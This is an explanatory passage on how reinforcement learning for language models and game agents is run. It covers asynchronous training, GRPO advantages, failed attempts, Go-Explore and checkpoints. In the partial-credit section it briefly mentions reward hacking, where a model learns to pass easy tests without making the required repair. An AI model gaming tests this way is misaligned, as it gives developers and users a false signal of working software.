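The simplest way to run a batch, called *synchronous* training, is to start all the attempts together, wait for the last one to finish, update the weights and start again. It works well if the attempts take about the same time, as games of noughts and crosses do.

Xiaomi's attempts, by contrast, varied widely in length. The developers measured 25 sources of tasks and found that the average attempt took 66 times as long in the slowest source as in the quickest. If the average is five minutes in the quickest source, it is five and a half hours in the slowest. In a synchronous system, a machine that finished a five-minute attempt would be idle for more than 98% of the time between updates.

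*Asynchronous* training avoids the wait. The system starts more attempts than it needs and grades each one as it finishes. As soon as it has enough graded attempts for a batch, it pauses the unfinished ones, updates the model's weights and resumes the paused attempts with the new weights. A programming attempt may therefore begin under one version of the model and end under another.

This takes some extra computation. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the text so far, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. These results depend on the weights, so after an update the model has to recalculate them for every paused attempt before continuing. Xiaomi's large batches reduce this work, because a larger batch means fewer updates, and so fewer recalculations, for the same number of attempts.

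There is also a statistical cost. The update is meant to improve the current model, but part of the evidence comes from an older one. Xiaomi set its limit on this lag, which researchers call *staleness*, at four updates. It also weights each token by a ratio:

ratio = probability under the current weights ÷ probability when the model wrote the token

If the older version gave a token a probability of 10% and the current version gives it 20%, the ratio is 2, and the token counts double. At the start of training, the system ignored tokens with a ratio below 0.2 or above 5. For example, it would ignore a token whose probability had fallen from 10% to 1%, a ratio of 0.1. The current model would rarely write that token, so the result of writing it is no longer useful for training.

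In an early version of OpenAI's Dota system, the machines sent in a game only when it was over. By then it could be several hours old, and the network had gone through thousands of updates. Berner and colleagues report that the changes calculated from such games were often useless or destructive. In the final system, the machines sent in 34 seconds of play at a time, which took about a minute to generate because the games ran at half speed. The network could learn from these fragments because it received some rewards during play and predicted how the rest of the game would go. Since it didn't have to wait for a game to end, slow games did little harm, even though a game could take up to two hours.

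In separate tests, a lag of about eight versions of OpenAI Five, or a few minutes, was enough to slow learning significantly. Xiaomi's lag of four updates could last about 17 hours. The two limits are closer than they look, because the eight versions contain 256 updates. How much the weights have changed since the model made an attempt matters more than the attempt's age.

Slow tasks can also drop out of the training unintentionally. If the system takes the first attempts to finish, the batch fills up with quick ones, and the model gets less practice at long jobs. Xiaomi therefore fixes each source's share of the batch and runs more copies of the slow tasks. Finishing 100 attempts an hour requires about eight copies running at once if each attempt lasts five minutes, and 550 if each lasts five and a half hours. A source also needs more copies if many of its groups contain only passes or only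 failures. The long tasks that most resemble a day's paid work therefore take up a far larger share of the machines than of the batch.

Running more copies of a model requires more than the GPUs it runs on. An attempt at a programming task spends part of its time waiting for tests to run on ordinary processors, and it may also need a second set of GPUs for the grading model. *ARL-Tangram* (2026) describes training systems that reserve these machines for an attempt from start to finish, which wastes a lot of capacity when the attempt is long. It proposes assigning them for one action at a time instead. Xiaomi does something similar with GPU memory. While an attempt waits for a tool, the system moves that attempt's stored results elsewhere to make room for another attempt that is ready to generate text.

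### What more machines cannot speed up

Asynchronous training keeps the machines busy, but it doesn't remove the sequence of updates. The clock time of a run is roughly:

clock time = number of updates × time per update

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, making about 7 million updates at 2.2 seconds each. Xiaomi's larger model trained for a little over five days, making about 30 updates at 4.2 hours each.

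Developers can't run all the updates at the same time, because each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced. They can't run all the attempts at the start either. By the twentieth update, the model has stopped making many of its early mistakes and has started to reach parts of the tasks it never reached before. To find its mistakes there, developers need new attempts made with nearly current weights, because a million extra attempts by the original model would mostly repeat the original mistakes.

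Extra machines can reduce the number of updates needed by making each one more accurate, but with diminishing returns. They can also shorten each update, but only to the length of the slowest step that cannot be divided any further. In a game that step may be exchanging the proposed changes between GPUs, while in longer tasks it is more likely to be the attempt itself.

Some results also take a long time to arrive. Suppose the task is to run a marketing campaign, and the score is the sales a month later. If each update depends on the results of the one before, thirty updates take two and a half years, however many campaigns run at once. Pausing and resuming attempts doesn't help, because the sales figures still take a month to arrive.

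A developer can shorten the wait by rewarding signs of progress before the end. OpenAI rewarded its Dota system for things such as gathering gold and killing enemy heroes. When it trained the one-against-one version on wins and losses only, learning was about ten times slower and stalled for a while partway through, though the program still reached the level of semi-professional players. The speedup depends on choosing signs that lead to success. A marketing system rewarded for clicks, which arrive within minutes, may learn to attract people who never buy anything.

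Another way to save time would be to learn more than once from the same attempt. This worked badly for the method behind OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of play two or three times could make learning twice as slow, and that with eight uses the network might never learn to play competently. A developer short of attempts therefore can't simply run the same ones through the same training system again. The finding applies to one method in early training, so it doesn't rule out reuse in general, and the researchers suggest looking for methods that tolerate older data better.

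### Robots and the physical world

Berner and colleagues expect their approach to work for any contest between two teams, provided computers can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it at once. Robots are a good test of how much that condition matters, because developers can train them in simulation or on the physical machine.

On a physical robot, the speed in the formula is about 1. A robot hand can turn a block only as fast as its motors and the block's weight allow, and when it drops the block, someone or something has to put it back. The only way to get more experience per day is to build more robots. A developer would need 65,700 robots working day and night to match OpenAI Five's 180 years of experience a day.

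In a simulation, the hand is a calculation like the Dota map, so a developer can copy it, speed it up and reset it at will. OpenAI used the training system it had built for Dota to train a network, entirely in simulation, to turn a block around in a robot hand, and then ran the network on a physical hand. In its 2019 account of OpenAI Five, OpenAI offers this as a reason to think that the need for huge amounts of experience may be less of a handicap than it seems. The network could use on a physical hand a skill it had learned in simulation, where experience is easier to get.

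No simulation is exact. If the simulated block is slightly more slippery than the real one, the network may learn a grip that works only on the simulated block. OpenAI dealt with this by varying the simulation, as it also did in Dota. In March 2017, its early one-against-one Dota program could defeat scripted opponents but did not cope well with human ones. OpenAI then randomly changed the characters' health, speed and other properties from one training game to the next, and the program began beating people. Later, when one human tester kept winning, OpenAI increased the variation and the tester started to lose. Its robotics team was using similar methods at the time to move skills from simulation to physical robots.

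For a robot hand, the varied properties might be the block's weight, its friction and the strength of the hand's motors. A network that copes with a thousand slightly different blocks has a fair chance of coping with the real one, which probably falls within that range. The network needs more practice, however, because it has to learn to handle the whole range of blocks rather than only the real one. The variation also only covers properties that the developers thought to include. If a cable on the real hand catches on its thumb and no simulated hand has a cable, the practice won't have prepared the network for it.

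The Dota evidence for variation is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI describes a sequence of events, not a controlled comparison, and the program was also training for longer. The robot hand is better evidence that a skill can transfer from simulation to hardware at all. But it is only one skill, with one block in one hand, and a rigid block is much easier to simulate than something like a wet towel.

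Practising on the real robot avoids the mismatch, because the real block always has the right friction. Whether it is practical depends on how many attempts the robot needs. Suppose each attempt takes a minute, including the reset. One robot working without a break makes 1,440 attempts a day, and 100 robots make 144,000. That is about the daily rate of Xiaomi's larger model, so 100 robots could match that run's total number of attempts in a little over five days. The same 100 robots would need 450 years to gather the 45,000 years of experience that OpenAI Five had.

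So a hundred robots are plenty for a learner that starts with a lot of relevant knowledge, as Xiaomi's model did, but far too few for one that starts from nothing, as OpenAI Five did. The estimate leaves out wear, breakages and the staff to look after the robots, and it assumes the robots are similar enough for one network to learn from all of them.

Laboratory experiments add a longer wait. Suppose a system is learning to choose growing conditions for cells, each experiment takes three days, and an automated laboratory can run 3,000 samples at a time. The table compares this with the other cases. The first two rows use the figures for OpenAI Five and MiMo-V2.6, and the last two are illustrations based on the assumptions above.

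| Kind of attempt | Time for one attempt | Attempts per day | Time for 30 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game of Dota 2 | 45 minutes at normal speed | About 2.1 million | About a minute |
| Xiaomi's tasks, mostly coding | From quick to 66 times as long, on average, depending on the source | About 144,000 | About 5 days |
| Handling an object with one of 100 robots | 1 minute | 144,000 | About 5 days, at 25,088 attempts per update |
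| Growing cells in one of 3,000 samples | 3 days | 1,000 | 90 days |

The last column matters most for the laboratory. With ten times as many samples, the system would get 10,000 results a day, but each update would still wait three days for the cells to grow, so 30 updates would still take 90 days. The extra samples would make each update more accurate, so the system might need fewer updates. Nobody has shown that the ratio from the Dota tests applies here, but if it did, eight times as many samples would cut the 90 days to 36.

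The robots in the table could use smaller batches and update more often because their results arrive every minute, but the laboratory can't do this. It could replace some of its experiments with a simulation of the cells, as OpenAI did for the hand, but building one would require knowing how the cells respond to different conditions, which is often what the laboratory is running a new experiment to find out.

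## Turning failed attempts into learning

On a hard task, most attempts fail. A person who fails can often work out why, but a training system may receive only a score of 0. It can learn from that score only by comparing the failed attempt with better ones, so what it learns depends heavily on which attempts it compares.

### Scoring attempts against each other

Xiaomi trained its models with *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. The "policy" is the set of probabilities from which a model draws its next token. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the system scores each attempt against the others.

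The simplest update would take the change in the weights that makes an attempt's tokens more probable and multiply it by that attempt's reward. Successes score 1 and failures score 0, so this reinforces everything the model wrote in the successful attempts and ignores the failed ones. It works on average but is very noisy. If all 16 attempts begin by restating the problem and 4 of them succeed, the update reinforces that restatement in all 4, although it made no difference to the result.

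Subtracting the group's average reward removes this effect. With 4 successes in 16, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. For the restated problem, four pushes of +0.75 and twelve of −0.25 cancel exactly. Over a very large number of attempts, the weights would move in the same direction with or without the subtraction. The failures help by cancelling the pushes on whatever they have in common with the successes.

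GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards are spread. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula, which apart from a tiny constant is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here four rewards are 0.75 from the mean and twelve are 0.25 from it, so the squared distances add up to 3. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root is 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

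Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more probable at the point where the model wrote it, and a negative one less probable. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 100%, so when one falls, others rise. Suppose a model gives three candidates 60%, 30% and 10%, and training on failures cuts the first to 50%. If the other two share the difference in proportion, they rise to 37.5% and 12.5%, even though the failures contain no information about which of them is better.

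Adding up the pushes across all the attempts identifies the useful steps without anyone having to label them. A step that appears in three of the four successes and one of the twelve failures gets a net push of 3 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +4.6. A step in one success and seven failures gets about −2.3. But the method is crude within any single attempt, because it penalises sound steps if the attempt fails and reinforces blunders if it succeeds.

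Xiaomi corrects some of these errors. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, a badly formed command to a tool gets no reinforcement when the attempt succeeds, and a heavier penalty than the surrounding tokens when the attempt fails. On most coding tasks, a grader model also ranks the successful solutions and shifts advantage towards the better ones. If four of 16 attempts succeed, each success starts with an advantage of +0.75, because Xiaomi doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the grader then gives two of the successes half the weight of the other two, rescaling moves the better two to +1.0 and the others to +0.5, which keeps their total at 3. The failures stay at −0.25.

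The table shows how the standard advantages depend on the number of successes. The last column gives the successes' total advantage, which always equals the total penalty on the failures.

| Successes in 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Each success | Each failure | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
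| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a lone success more than twice the weight of each success in a group with four. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves out this division because it makes the advantage of a rare success grow without limit as the success rate approaches zero. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) also traces disproportionate weights on single attempts to this step. The choice may matter little in practice, since Khatri and colleagues found similar performance on mathematics problems whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all.

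### When every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is also 0. With attempts as long as Xiaomi's, the model has then produced about two million tokens without any change to its weights. The weights also don't change when all 16 succeed, but in that case the model has less left to learn about the problem.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains both successes and failures is:

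1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

At a success rate of 1%, all 16 attempts in a group fail 85% of the time, so only about 15% of groups give any learning signal. The next table compares groups of 16 with groups of 512.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with a signal | Groups of 512 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 40% |
| 1% | 15% | 99% |
| 10% | 81% | Almost all |
| 50% | Almost all | Almost all |

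*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows, for a simplified version of GRPO, that the weight update is largest at a success rate of 50%. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. Unlike a school curriculum, it has no way to prepare the model for problems beyond that edge.

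*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares the share of problems on which every attempt fails with performance at many points in training, and finds a strong negative correlation (−0.86). This is weaker evidence that such problems harm training than it looks, because a worse model fails every attempt on more problems, so the correlation would appear even if they did no harm.

Many developers drop these groups. Khatri and colleagues found that dropping them, and removing problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, each raised the level training eventually reached. But dropping a group saves only the computation needed for the update, because the model has already made the attempts. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews other fixes, including one that calculates advantages from how uncertain the model was about each token, and concludes that finding a principled signal for such groups is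 still an open problem.

### Making the problem easier

Some of the clearest evidence is for giving the model easier problems first. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained models on a graph-search task that the models never solved at the start. Rewards along the way, incentives for more varied attempts and more precise credit for individual steps didn't help if the model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set, with no change to the training method, eventually enabled the model to solve the original task. The task is artificial, and the researchers had to write their own versions of several methods because the official code wasn't available, so the failures may not all carry over to other settings.

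A developer can also make the same problem easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* does this by giving the model the beginning of a reference solution and adjusting how much of the solution is revealed. If a model can't write a ten-step proof but can finish one from step eight about half the time, it can practise from step eight and then from earlier steps. On the paper's hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, and revealing part of the solution made a substantial fraction of the unsolved ones learnable. Because the method needs a reference solution, it only works on problems someone has already solved.

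*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts and rewrites them in easier formats. Training on the easier versions also improved the model's performance on the original problems. However, easier formats can reward bad reasoning, because guesses are more likely to be right. With four answers to choose from, for example, a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

The mix of training problems also matters. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that training only on hard problems made a model much worse at easier ones. Making half the problems easier largely prevented this and only slightly reduced the model's performance on the hard ones. Adding very easy problems as well didn't help and sometimes did harm.

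Failed attempts can also guide what to practise next. In *SENTINEL* (2026), one component looks for recurring errors in a model's failed attempts at using tools, and another writes tasks that target them. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) finds short phrases that predict failure. In a small model practising school mathematics, phrases such as "there's a mistake" appeared in about 7% of late attempts. Those attempts succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. The model had learned to write that it would recheck its work, but not how to recheck it. After further training on text containing such phrases, it used them more often, and the attempts that included them succeeded more often than before.

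### Making more attempts at each problem

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they also take more computation. At a success rate of 1%, 512 attempts produce about five successes however the system groups them. In 32 groups of 16, about five groups contain a success and the system discards the other 27. In one group of 512, the system can compare the same five successes with all the failures, so it can also learn from the failures it would otherwise discard.

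*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. The researchers continued its training with either 16 or 512 attempts per problem. The table compares the two at similar training times.

| | 16 attempts per problem | 512 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts usable for training | 41% | 62% |
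| Attempts made per second | 36.5 | 72.4 |
| Further training time | 134 hours | 123 hours |
| Mathematics score (61.69 before) | 62.02 | 62.85 |
| Programming score (52.00 before) | 52.74 | 53.48 |
| Reasoning score (61.29 before) | 61.45 | 62.82 |

The larger groups were more useful, and they were also faster to produce because the chips work more efficiently on many attempts at the same problem. They yielded about 45 usable attempts a second instead of 15. This tripling improved the scores by only about one point, although the scores were still rising when training continued to 174 hours.

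The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because the runs with larger groups also used eight times as many attempts per step. They used 512 attempts at each of 128 problems, or 65,536 in total, while the others used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or 8,192. Some of the benefit may come from the larger total. Liu and colleagues also compared only two group sizes, so their results can't show the size at which further increases begin to help less.

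Cheng and colleagues tested groups from 8 to 2,048 attempts, using about 120,000 GPU-hours in all. They divided a fixed budget in three ways:

total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

The best group size rose with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, groups of 512 did best at the largest budgets, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On problems it solved at most 6.25% of the time, the best size levelled off sooner, and groups of 512 gave a worse final result than smaller ones.

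Even a large group of attempts at a very hard problem often contains no success, and every extra attempt leaves less of the budget for updates. Cheng and colleagues argue that smaller groups and more updates let the model build on the problems where it already gets some reward.

The best group size also depends on the goal. On hard problems, larger groups helped the model solve more problems at least once in four tries, while smaller groups were better for solving the same problem every time. On problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, larger groups increased the number solved occasionally but lowered the average reward. A mathematician who can check a proof might prefer occasional success, but a company automating its accounts needs consistent results. The choice hardly matters at ordinary sizes. When Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 while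 keeping the total batch fixed, the results were almost the same.

### Partial credit and changed goals

Partial credit can distinguish better failures from worse ones. If a programming task has ten tests, an attempt that passes seven can get a higher score than one that passes two, even though neither solves the task. Sixteen failed attempts would then have different advantages. The risk is a form of reward hacking, in which the model learns to pass the easy tests and never makes the repair the task requires.

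The evidence on rewards along the way is mixed. Rewards for gathering gold and killing heroes made OpenAI's one-against-one Dota program learn about ten times faster, but intermediate rewards didn't help Prakash and Buvanesh's models. The intermediate points have to be within the model's reach and also lead towards the goal. Xiaomi's quality scores don't solve the all-fail problem, because they are multiplied by the test result, so 16 successful attempts can get different scores but 16 failed attempts all get 0.

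Another remedy is to change the goal after the attempt. Suppose a robot has to push a block to the left corner of a table and pushes it to the right edge instead. The attempt failed, but it is still an example of how to push a block to the right edge. *Hindsight experience replay* changes the recorded goal to the right edge and the reward from 0 to 1. The system can then learn to push blocks to many other places even if the robot never reaches the left corner, and some of that skill should help with the corner.

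This method works when almost any result could have been the goal. Wherever a robot leaves a block, putting it there could have been the task. The method is harder to apply to most work that language models do. For example, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is rarely the right answer to another problem worth solving.

*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) uses failed robot attempts without changing the goal. It trains a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and the robot's control program then practises inside it. Failed attempts can help train the model because even a bad push shows how a block moves. After the researchers added 8,000 failed attempts, the control program's average success rate rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, while that of a program that simply imitated the recorded attempts fell from 15.1% to 13.6%.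 The gain is smaller than the reported spread in the results, about two percentage points, so it is weak evidence that the failures helped. But the way the data is used matters, since imitation copies the mistakes as well.

### Written accounts of what went wrong

A failed programming attempt leaves a record of the commands the model ran, the error messages and the test output, which together contain much more information than a score of 0. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on its own explanations of such records.

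The model tries to repair some software and sees the available feedback. It then writes an account of an important decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction and when the lesson would apply. The system trains the model to predict the text of that account, as in pre-training, but doesn't train it on the actions in the attempt. The score doesn't directly affect the update. The model can't see its earlier accounts in later attempts, so any improvement has to come from the changed weights.

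On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, the model's score rose from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates of training on explanations. A version trained with GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates. The gap is only six tasks, too few to show that explanations work better. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Light and colleagues report 26.8% for training on explanations in their summary and 29.0% in the main text, compared with 25.3% for GRPO. The methods differed more in speed, with training on explanations reaching 49.0% on Verified after 1.3 hours and GRPO taking 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%.

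The comparison should have favoured GRPO, since the researchers chose training problems on which the model had both succeeded and failed. But the explanations stopped helping after about 20 updates, which Light and colleagues think is because the explanations became repetitive. These results come from one small model on one kind of work.

Explanations can also produce an update when every attempt fails. In separate runs, Light and colleagues trained the model on single tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, it solved one task 1.75% of the time and another 3.29%. GRPO with pass-or-fail scores would have had no training signal until an attempt succeeded.

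These two gains may be smaller than they look, because 64 failures don't prove that the original success rate was zero. A model with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about 32% of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29% would do so about 12% of the time. A third task gives better evidence of improvement, because the model solved it 2 times in 64 (about 3%) before training and about 12% of the time afterwards.

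There is also some evidence that explanations help to identify which steps were good. Light and colleagues had a stronger model label each step in a set of old attempts as correct or incorrect. After training on explanations, 32% of the correct steps had become more probable, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. After the first ten updates of GRPO, the figures were nearly equal, at 44% and 45%.

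*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) also reports gains from written feedback, describing a system that learned from critiques and needed fewer than half as many training steps. It may also matter whose failures a model learns from. *ReflectRL* (2026) prompts a weaker model to reflect on stronger models' failed attempts, and finds these much more useful than the weaker model's own failures. This may be because a stronger model's failed attempt is more likely to contain a good plan with only one mistake to correct.

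### Training on failures alone

Some experiments train models only on their failures. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports training two of Alibaba's Qwen models on mathematics by making their wrong answers less probable. The trained models outperformed the originals whether they had one attempt at a problem or up to 256, and they often matched or beat models trained with GRPO. Training only on correct answers improved the first attempt but made the model less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, because the attempts became too similar.

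A model can learn the right answer without ever getting a reward for it, because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. Suppose a model uses a wrong method 40% of the time, the right one 35% of the time and various others 25% of the time. If training eliminates the wrong method and the remaining methods divide its probability in proportion to their own, the right method rises to 58%. If the model had used the right method only 0.1% of the time, the same change would raise it to 0.17%.

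This suggests that failures are most useful to a model that can already produce a good alternative. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that training on failures alone worked well where models were already strong, but brought no noticeable improvement where they were weak. In those cases, training on successes alone worked better.

Training a model to avoid failed attempts is also very different from training it to imitate them. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment in which a model first learned to predict solutions that used varied methods but all ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did worse on all six tests than a model without that earlier training.

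### How little one attempt teaches

Even when a group does give a signal, each score contains very little information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measures this information in bits. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

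A pass-or-fail score contains one bit only if the model succeeds half the time. Otherwise one result is more predictable, and the average information is lower:

bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 0.81 bits of information when the success rate is 25%. At 1% it provides only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure.

Pre-training provides information with every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. But common tokens are easier to guess than rare ones, and the preceding text narrows the choice further. Ord estimates that the next token offers about three bits of new information late in pre-training.

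In Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, an attempt was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. If it ends in one bit, pre-training provides 330,000 to 450,000 times as much information per token:

3 bits × 110,000 tokens ÷ 1 bit = 330,000

3 bits × 150,000 tokens ÷ 1 bit = 450,000

Ord arrives at ratios from 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on the length of the attempts. The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer, because the model writes more tokens for a single result.

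The totals differ just as much. If scored only as pass or fail, the 752,640 attempts in the larger Xiaomi model's run would provide at most 752,640 bits, or about 94 kilobytes. The 27 trillion tokens in the text stage of its pre-training, at three bits each, would provide about 10 terabytes, more than 100 million times as much. Xiaomi's quality scores contained more than one bit each, so the true limit for reinforcement learning was somewhat higher. Even with so little information, the run produced a large gain, raising the model's DeepSWE score by about 14 points.

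Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits and that a model may not absorb all the information in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit, though he doubts a model could get more than a few useful bits from a more detailed score. The bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is useful for very little.

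The limit also applies only to the score. Error messages and test results contain far more than one bit of information, and a model can use some of it by training on explanations of them, as Light and colleagues' model did.

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning can make a model very skilled at whatever a developer chooses to train it on, but gives it much less general ability than pre-training does. He points to DeepMind's Atari programs, for which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Xiaomi found some transfer, but between much more similar tasks. It trained a model to program using four sets of tools, and the model's average score with three unfamiliar sets rose from about 50% to 66%. Those tasks still involved programming, so the result is little evidence of whether training on software would help with, say, medicine.

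### A small signal with little noise

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue that the score is more useful than its small number of bits suggests. They say that all the useful information in reinforcement learning is in the rewards, so k pass-or-fail attempts at a problem provide at most k bits. But the training process can separate that information from everything else in the attempts. Habits that don't affect the result appear in both successes and failures, so their effects cancel over many attempts, as they did for the restated problem.

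A model trained on a worked solution learns to reproduce incidental details along with the mathematics. If the solution uses the letter n for a number and begins with "First", the model learns both, because nothing in the training marks them as unimportant. Morris and colleagues therefore predicted that reinforcement learning would need to store much less information in the weights than training on worked solutions.

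They tested this by letting training adjust only a few numbers. Fixed random patterns spread the effect of those numbers across a model with 7.6 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 91% after reinforcement learning with 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions gave 83%. With 120 numbers, the model scored 95% after reinforcement learning and 84% after training on worked solutions.

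The size of the improvement is unclear. Morris and colleagues give a starting score of 76% in the text, but their table of results lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one. The score with 13 numbers is 91.8% in the table, which would make the gain less than four points instead of 15.

The results on a wider range of mathematics tests are more convincing. Across six tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training could adjust only 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when it could change every weight. The 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, therefore produced about two-thirds of the full improvement, and 196 numbers produced 87% of it.

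Thirteen numbers, or 26 bytes, hold far too little information to teach a model mathematics it had never learned. The model must already have been able to do most of the reasoning, and the training made it use that ability more consistently. Morris and colleagues also mention that the Qwen models they used may have been pre-trained on similar problems. Their results therefore explain how a few bits can improve a score so much, but they don't resolve Ord's concern about general ability.

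A clean signal still takes many attempts, because the irrelevant differences cancel only on average. The GSM8K training used 90,000 attempts, with four at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. That is practical for short mathematics answers but much less practical for long work. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that if each practice project lasts a month, a model gets only one bit of information from a month of work.

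## Saving, stopping and restarting training runs

When a long attempt fails near the end, starting again from the beginning repeats all the work that went well. A developer can avoid this by saving the environment partway through, and can also save the learner itself in case later training makes it worse. "Restarting" can therefore mean starting the attempt over, returning the environment to a saved point, or going back to an earlier version of the learner.

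| What restarts | What goes back | What the learner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt | The environment, to its starting state | Everything it has learned |
| A position within an attempt | The environment, to a chosen moment | Everything it has learned |
| A training run | The weights and the rest of the training state | Only what it had learned at the time of the save |

### Returning to a position within an attempt

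Suppose a game has five obstacles in a row, and a program pressing buttons at random gets past each one a tenth of the time. About one attempt in 100,000 will get past all five. If the program can save the game after each obstacle and restart from there, it needs about ten tries per obstacle, or 50 in all.

Go-Explore, a method from Uber's AI laboratory, works on this principle. Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman (2019), in *Go-Explore*, introduced it for games in which rewards are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning hardly gets started. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached and repeats four steps:

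1. It picks a situation from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. It restores the game to that exact moment.
3. It presses random buttons for 100 moves, repeating the previous button 95% of the time so that it keeps going in one direction.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive. If it has reached a known situation with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old entry.

To keep the archive small, the program shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats all screens that produce the same image as one situation.

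An ordinary learner can find a promising passage in a game, wander off and forget how to get back. Even if it remembers the way, the random moves it makes to explore can take it off course before it arrives. Restoring a saved game avoids both problems.

Exploring this way produces a list of button presses, which is useless if the game changes even slightly. A second stage therefore trains a network on the best lists, in a version of the game that sometimes repeats a button press on its own. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) did this for eleven hard Atari games in *First return, then explore*. The table shows five of them.

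| Game | Best earlier program | Average human | Score from exploring | Score of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,351 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Freeway | 34 | 30 | 34 | 34 |

The trained network beat the average human in all eleven games, and it beat the best earlier program in ten and tied with it on Freeway. The network often outscored the exploration stage, partly because it could learn from the best of ten exploration runs. On Gravitar, however, it reached only 57% of the exploration score. The second stage needed so much computation that Ecoffet and colleagues didn't attempt it for the other 44 games they explored.

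Go-Explore also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. The arm earned a reward only when it finished the task, and a standard learning method never earned one in a billion frames of practice. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and the trained network succeeded in 99% of trials.

Nobody can return a physical robot arm and the object it has just dropped to an earlier moment, so Ecoffet and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that has to play its way back to each saved situation. When both versions had extra information about rooms and keys, the version that played its way back averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and the version that restored the game averaged 1,731,645. The versions also train the network differently, so restoring the game may not account for the whole gap. The lower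 score is still about twenty times the human average, so returning to a promising place before exploring helps even when the algorithm can't restore the game.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. The optimizer usually keeps running averages of earlier gradients and uses them to set the size of each step, so without them the first steps after a restart can be too large or too small. A checkpoint also normally records how many updates the run has made, its position in the training data and its current settings, most importantly the *learning rate*, which scales every change to the weights.

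Going back to a checkpoint loses every update made since it was saved. If breakdowns come at random, a developer who saves after every tenth update loses about five updates per breakdown on average. For Xiaomi's larger model, at about $87,000 an update, that loss would be more than $400,000. Saving more often reduces the loss but takes up time and storage.

Xiaomi's system can reuse attempts that finished before a breakdown if they are within its staleness limit. The update they were meant for is still lost.

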